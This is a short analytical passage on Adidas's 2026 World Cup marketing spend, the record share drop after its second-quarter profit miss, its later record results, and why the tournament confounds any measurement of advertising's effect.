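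In the second quarter of 2026, around the football World Cup, Adidas (2026) increased marketing and point-of-sale spending by 30% to €924 million, from 12.0% to 13.7% of sales. Revenue grew by 14% after adjusting for currency changes, but operating profit was €574 million, below the €623 million analysts expected. Pasquini reports in *Adidas shares plunge record 19% as World Cup bump falls short* that the shares fell by a record 19% in a day. Gulden, the chief executive, said he would not sacrifice marketing to improve short-term profit.

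*Adidas reports record Q3 results as apparel and DTC drive growth* (Singsit, 2026) reports that the company's revenue and operating profit reached their highest levels to date in the next quarter. That is encouraging for Gulden but weak evidence about brand advertising. *Adidas reports record revenue and profit* (Neerman, 2026) describes a higher profit forecast, but a large refund of American import duties contributed to it. The marketing figure also doesn't separate brand ads from performance ads. And because Adidas raised its spending for a World Cup, which would have increased football shirt sales anyway, a mix model fitted to its 2026 sales would have trouble separating the effect of the spending from the effect of the tournament.
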